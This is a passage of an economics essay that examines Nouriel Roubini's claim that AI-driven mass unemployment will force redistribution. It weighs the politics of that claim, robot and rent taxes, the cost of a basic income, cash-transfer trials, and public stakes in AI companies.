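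The economist Dani Rodrik (2016) offers a reason why the backlash might change direction. People in Latin America experienced globalisation mainly through trade and foreign investment, and the backlash there went to the left. In most of Europe, immigration was more prominent and the backlash went to the right. By this reasoning, AI could help the left because its owners are rich and visible. But robots also differ from immigration, and their spread still helped the radical right. Rodrik also writes in his Project Syndicate column that the left lacked a clear programme for changing capitalism, and voters can hardly choose redistribution if no party offers it.

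Few politicians propose compensation in debates about AI. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) analysed 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Of the proposals for responding to AI's effects on work, 55.2% were for investment and faster adoption, 21.8% for regulation and 20.6% for training. Only 2.3% were for compensation, a category that includes unemployment insurance and basic income. Radical-right parties mostly supported adoption, so they may win the votes of people who fear automation without promising to slow it down or compensate those it harms. Compensation may become more popular once more people have lost jobs, but for now parliaments show little sign of the movement that Roubini expects.

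Voters' attitudes are more mixed. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United States, Britain, Denmark and India. The 26% who valued their jobs mainly for the pay were the most supportive of redistribution, but also the keenest to dismantle existing political institutions. People who valued work for its purpose, companionship or status reacted more sharply to the prospect that AI would harm jobs in their industry, and became more inclined to see the political system as "rigged". The survey can't show that fear of AI causes these views, since pessimists may expect the worst of both technology and politics. If fear of AI does cause them, money alone may not calm those angriest about losing their work.

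Roubini's case is stronger if unemployment really approaches 80%. In 2016 he argued that the losers were a minority, as are the workers in the robot studies. Four-fifths of the population could win any election on a promise of cash, even if many of them voted on other issues. The pandemic also showed that sudden, widespread job losses can bring help quickly. In March 2020 Congress approved payments of up to $1,200 per adult and an extra $600 a week for the unemployed, and Trump signed the law. But the money was temporary, and the government borrowed it instead of taxing the rich. AI may also destroy jobs one industry at a time, so the people who lose them could remain a minority for many years.

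### If democracy fails

Roubini's condition, "as long as there is democracy", is puzzling, because citizens of a democracy can vote for redistribution without a revolution. Several of the uprisings he cited in 2011 took place in Arab autocracies, where people could not vote for it. He probably means that voters would vote out any government that refused to share the gains. In November, BigGo Finance quoted him as saying that redistribution "will occur" at 80% unemployment, without mentioning the condition.

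His own columns give reasons to doubt that the condition will hold, because inequality could destroy the democracy he relies on to correct it. In 2017 he warned that pluto-populists have long turned democracies into autocracies. In his 2024 column *Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Stupidity*, he wrote that inequality had triggered a backlash against liberal democracy and helped "populist, autocratic, and violent political movements". He partly blamed that inequality on globalisation and labour-saving technology, and added that people were already using AI to spread disinformation and manipulate elections.

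The record of rich democracies is somewhat reassuring. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in 1997 that no democracy had ever collapsed at an income per person higher than Argentina's in 1975. But governments in those countries needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states serve their people partly because of this need, and that AI could remove it. In Roubini's forecast, 80% of people would have no jobs, so they could not strike.

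The threat of revolt can force elites to make concessions even without democracy. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that European elites gave poorer men the vote in the nineteenth century because they feared revolution and because nobody would have trusted a promise to redistribute, which the rich could have broken once the unrest ended. The threat would be weaker against rulers who could use machines to watch and police the population.

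Oil states are perhaps the closest existing parallel, since their rulers live mainly on oil income and depend little on their people's work. In 2011, as uprisings toppled other Arab leaders, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in spending on housing, jobs and benefits. Equatorial Guinea also grew rich from oil, but most of its people remained poor under a president who had taken power in 1979.

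## Taxing the winners, basic income and public ownership

Roubini is much more definite about whether governments will redistribute than about how. In *The AI Threat*, he wrote that "it's time to tax the winners" and admitted that this looked like a political minefield. He wanted the tax to be progressive (Daniel, 2022, *Fortune speaks to Nouriel Roubini*) and thought it irrelevant whether the winners owed their gains to luck or hard work. He named no rate or design then or in his 2026 interviews.

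### Taxing robots, capital or rents

Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that Bill Gates proposed in 2017 to tax robots like the workers they replace, which could also slow automation. Roubini wrote that taxing robots "really amounts to almost the same thing" as taxing their owners.

He is roughly right about who pays, but the two taxes give companies different incentives. A robot tax makes robots more expensive compared with workers, so companies buy fewer of them. A tax on profits is the same whether a company earned them with robots or with people. Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles concluded in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022) that a robot tax makes sense only while the labour force still includes workers who are too late in their careers to change occupation, and that the best rate is zero once those workers retire.

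A government that taxes owners must still choose between taxing all their capital income and taxing only rents. A rent is profit above the normal return, the minimum investors need to fund a project. Suppose two data centres cost $100 million each and the normal return is 6%. One earns $6 million a year. The other runs a dominant AI model and earns $20 million. A 40% tax on all capital income would take $2.4 million from the first, leaving its investors with less than the normal return, so they would not build it. A 40% tax on rents would take nothing from the first and $5.6 million from the second, and investors would still build both.

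This choice matters a great deal for Roubini because growth of 10% a year needs enormous investment. A heavy tax on all capital income could slow the growth that is supposed to pay for redistribution. A tax on rents avoids this problem, but it raises much less if competition turns AI into a cheap commodity. The winner-take-all markets he expects would produce large rents, so a rent tax would suit his forecast, although he has not proposed one.

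### A "means-tested" basic income

Ex-post redistribution means taxing people's market incomes and transferring the money to others. Roubini argues that the United States already does this on a large scale. In the February interview he listed Medicare, Medicaid, Social Security, unemployment and disability benefits and food stamps, called the whole system a means-tested UBI, and said, "We'll have to make it bigger."

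The phrase contradicts itself, since a UBI has no means test. But a UBI and a means-tested benefit can leave each person with the same income. Suppose a means-tested benefit pays $12,000 to someone who earns nothing and shrinks by 50 cents for each dollar earned, reaching zero at $24,000. A UBI of $12,000 with a 50% tax on the first $24,000 of earnings would leave each person with the same income as that benefit does.

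The main difference is that American benefits leave many people out. Social Security and Medicare go mainly to older people, whatever their wealth. Unemployment insurance usually ends after about six months. After that, a healthy, childless 40-year-old whose occupation has disappeared would receive almost no cash, yet this is the kind of person Roubini expects AI to put out of work. Congress has been moving away from unconditional help. Its 2025 tax and spending law extended the work requirement for food stamps to people up to age 64 and required states to introduce one for many adults on Medicaid by 2027.

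Roubini cites New York City's top marginal rate of 54% as evidence that taxes are already high. A top marginal rate applies only to income above a threshold. If a tax takes 20% of the first $100,000 and 54% of everything above it, someone who earns $200,000 pays $74,000, an average of 37%. The 54% is the combined rate on the highest wages: 37% in federal income tax, 2.35% for Medicare, 10.9% to the state and 3.9% to the city.

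The owners of AI companies mostly get rich as their shares rise in value. The top federal tax rate on long-term capital gains is 23.8%, and they owe it only when they sell. Akcan Balkir, Emmanuel Saez, Danny Yagan and Gabriel Zucman estimated in 2025 that the 400 richest Americans paid about 24% of their income in taxes of all kinds between 2018 and 2020, compared with 30% for the whole population and 45% for people with the highest labour incomes. The present system is therefore relatively light on the people Roubini expects to gain most from AI.

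Federal revenue depends heavily on wages. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied about 85% of it in the 2025 fiscal year, and most of that came from pay. If a government takes 30% of labour income and 15% of capital income, and the labour share drops from 60% to 20%, its revenue falls from 24% of output to 18%. Revenue would still triple in dollars if output quadrupled, but it would fall in the meantime if the labour share dropped before the growth came.

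In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2025), Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood find that consumption taxes could become the main source of revenue once AI displaces most labour. Owners would pay tax on the profits they spent, while reinvested profits would go untaxed and add to growth. Later, autonomous AI systems might absorb so much of the economy's output that human consumption would be too small a tax base, and governments would have to tax the systems themselves. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing stock, because taking more now leaves less to grow, and the best rate depends on how much people value the present over the future.

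### What a basic income would cost

In 2022 Roubini considered a UBI impossible for the time being. He told Fortune that giving every American $1,000 a month would cost "literally 20% of GDP". His estimate was too high. Paying all 333 million Americans would have cost about $4 trillion a year, or 15% of GDP, and paying only adults would have cost about 12%.

The US now has about 270 million adults, so the same payment would cost $3.2 trillion a year. That is about a tenth of US output, which was roughly $31 trillion a year at the end of 2025, and three-fifths of federal revenue in fiscal 2025. The net cost would be lower today because many workers would pay back in tax what they received, but if 80% of people had no wages, few of those people could pay much back.

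Dropping other benefits would save money but hurt some people who depend on them. Asia Times reports that Roubini expects a UBI to replace Social Security, unemployment compensation and other benefits, with taxes on AI covering part of the cost. The average retired worker receives about $2,000 a month from Social Security, so replacing it with a UBI of $1,000 a month would roughly halve that income. Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs* reports that Acemoglu called replacing all other welfare with a UBI a "terrible idea" because people with severe health conditions could lose care so that billionaires could receive cash.

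Growth makes a UBI cheaper only if the payment rises more slowly than average income. The table uses Roubini's growth path and a constant population.

| Payment | Share of output today | In 2040 (output 1.8 times today's) | In 2050 (output 4 times today's) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 a year per adult, adjusted only for inflation | 10% | 6% | 3% |
| $12,000 a year per adult, rising with average income | 10% | 10% | 10% |
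| Half the average income to 80% of people | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The first row supports Roubini's optimism, since a rich country could easily afford to keep everyone at a level that seems modest today. But $12,000 would be a tiny income in an economy where the average had quadrupled. In the third row, people without work do not fall so far behind. Even there, the other fifth of the population would keep 60% of output, so each would have three times the average income.

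Paying for the third row could also conflict with 10% growth. If growth that fast takes investment of 45% of output, as in the earlier illustration, only 55% is left for consumption, ignoring foreign trade. People receiving the payments would consume up to 40% of output, leaving about 15% for the remaining fifth of the population and for public services such as schools and defence. The government could leave more for consumption by accepting slower growth, but it would then have less to share out later.

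Timing is another difficulty. Rogoff (2026), a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, thinks AI is more likely to worsen budget deficits before it improves them, because governments facing widespread disruption may stop worrying about fiscal prudence. Roubini's growth path is consistent with this, since most of the growth comes in the 2040s.

Countries without large AI companies would have little to tax even then. In *The AI Threat*, Roubini expected winners in parts of Europe, China and North America, but he expected many other countries to be "swept under by technological unemployment". A UBI paid for by American taxes on American companies would not help a call-centre worker in Manila. Roubini has not proposed any transfer between countries.

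### Cash without work

OpenResearch, a non-profit founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, ran a trial of unconditional cash in Texas and Illinois from 2020 to 2023. It gave 1,000 randomly chosen people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and gave a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues published the effects on work in 2024. Recipients were two percentage points less likely to work than the control group and worked about 1.3 hours a week less. Excluding the payments, their incomes were about $1,500 a year lower, a difference equal to about an eighth of the $12,000 they received each year.

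Recipients spent the money mainly on basic needs, but the wider benefits were modest. Quartz reports no significant improvement in physical health or academic performance. According to a companion paper on health, recipients felt less stress and mental distress in the first year, but this benefit had disappeared by the second.

Critics of basic income worry most that people would work less, and the trial suggests that they would work only slightly less. But working less would hardly matter in an economy where machines do nearly everything, and the trial provides little evidence about such an economy. Its recipients lived among people with jobs and could look for work themselves. They knew the payments would stop after three years. There were too few of them to affect prices or wages, and nobody had to pay higher taxes to fund the payments.

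Alaska offers evidence on payments that are universal and permanent. The state invests part of its oil revenue in a fund and pays every resident a dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a year. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found in 2022 that the dividend had not reduced employment overall, although more people worked part-time. But the dividend is too small to live on, so Alaskans still need jobs.

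Roubini doubted in 2022 that money would be enough. He told Daniel that people do not want a welfare cheque for life because it makes them feel like "parasites". He was not sure that either the winners or those left behind would accept a UBI. In *The AI Threat* he imagined recipients playing video games all day and taking drugs that lead to "deaths of despair". Anne Case and Angus Deaton use that phrase for deaths from suicide, drugs and alcohol, which they link to the long decline of good jobs for Americans without a degree.

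He supported this fear by citing the more than 100,000 fatal drug overdoses in the United States in 2021. Overdose deaths fell to about 80,000 in 2024 with little change in employment, so they evidently depend on much besides work, including which drugs are on sale. His essay also mentions community service in exchange for UBI. That might give recipients a purpose, but the payment would no longer be unconditional, and somebody would have to find useful tasks for millions of people when machines do most things better.

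### Public ownership

Ex-ante redistribution spreads ownership, wealth or services beforehand, so that market incomes start out less unequal. Roubini has applied the idea to several different policies. In 2022 he suggested giving each person a share in all firms, and also mentioned "universal basic provision", meaning better public services. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI uses the same phrase for something closer to a right of access to powerful AI, according to Addis Fortune (2025). In July 2026 Roubini told Bloomberg that the government would "take over some fraction of the big tech firms", as Ma reports. In November his examples were universal inheritance and universal health care.

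He called the July version "some form of socialism", although in 2011 he had rejected Marx's faith in socialism. His remedies then, quoted by Time, were more progressive taxes, public investment, stronger safety nets and the break-up of banks that were too big to fail. His position has changed less than the word "socialism" suggests. Norway's government owns about a third of its domestic stock market by value, and Norway is still a market economy. A minority stake in a few technology companies would be less public ownership than Norway already has.

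In July, Roubini gave the example of OpenAI's reported offer of a 5% stake to the US government. Axios described the talks as very preliminary and said that OpenAI wanted other AI companies to contribute similar stakes, which would probably require an act of Congress. Tom's Hardware valued the stake at $42.6 billion in *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, based on OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. In October, Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026).

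These stakes are very small compared with the cost of a basic income. A 5% stake in a $1 trillion company is worth $50 billion, enough for a one-time payment of about $185 to each American adult. If the government instead kept the shares and paid out 5% of their value annually, each adult would get about $9 a year. The federal government already has a much larger claim on company profits through its 21% corporate tax.

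Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed something ten times as large. His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with annual sales above $200 million. His Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that a 5% annual dividend would give everyone in America a little over $1,000 a year. A 50% stake in the country's leading AI companies would thus pay for about one month a year of the basic income that Roubini priced in 2022. Even this is optimistic, because large technology companies pay dividends of far less than 5%, so the fund would probably have to sell shares to pay that much.

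A fund earning a 5% return would need about $65 trillion to pay every adult $12,000 a year, close to the value of the whole US stock market at the end of 2025. Of Roubini's ownership proposals, only his 2022 proposal to give everyone shares in all firms is on that scale. It would also work well in the future he forecasts, since people who owned the machines would gain as the labour share fell. But the government would have to take the shares from their present owners, which amounts to a wealth tax, or buy them with money from taxes or borrowing. The proposal's advantage over later taxation is that the government could acquire the shares before AI makes them more valuable. The government's 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel had risen in value by nearly 400% within a year, according to Axios, although other chip stocks were also rising.

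Public ownership also creates a conflict of interest, because a government that profits from an AI company has a financial reason to let it release a dangerous model. Sanders instead wants a public commission to use its votes to block harmful decisions. 鲍, in *美国版“AI全民红利”？*, reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI lead, warned that government ownership could lead to a system of mass surveillance and social credit. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be offering shares as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty in making profits.

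Politicians and executives nevertheless seem to find ownership more attractive than cash. Vice President JD Vance said that President Trump supported giving Americans a stake in AI companies and preferred "pre-distribution" to handing out money, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. Altman said in July 2025 that he was still "kind of excited" about universal basic income, but a year later Ma reported that Altman had backed away from it. He had also long favoured shared ownership, and his earlier proposed "American Equity Fund" would have taxed large companies and private land at 2.5% a year.

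### Signs that redistribution has begun

Roubini said in November that redistribution was already under way. One of his examples, according to BigGo Finance, was large gifts by business leaders to "Trump Accounts", a federal savings programme for children. The government puts $1,000 into an account for each child born from 2025 to 2028, and the money goes into funds that track US shares. Later that week Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that one of Anthropic's founders also planned a large donation, according to EconoTimes' *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation* (2026).

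The accounts resemble a very small universal inheritance. If shares return 5% a year after inflation, $1,000 becomes about $2,400 by the time the child is 18. Families may add up to $5,000 a year, and if they add the maximum every year, the child would have about $143,000. The programme could therefore widen the wealth gap among young adults without much larger public deposits or gifts aimed at poorer children. A real universal inheritance would be affordable. Giving $100,000 to each of the roughly 4.2 million Americans who turn 18 every year would cost a little over 1% of output. At the same 5% return, each would get $5,000 a year, less than half of the $12,000 a year they would get from Roubini's $1,000 a month.

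His other example was the growing discussion of wealth taxes, although California had just rejected one. It was a one-time 5% tax on the fortunes of the state's roughly 200 billionaires. Supporters expected it to raise about $100 billion, mostly for health care. That is enough to pay each of California's 31 million adults $1,000 a month for about three months. Opponents argued that billionaires would leave and take their future taxes with them. This is a serious objection to a state tax but a weaker one to a federal tax, since Americans owe federal tax wherever they live. Most Californian voters still have jobs and may vote differently if AI takes them, but they rejected a tax that almost none of them would have had to pay, in the state where many of the AI fortunes are.
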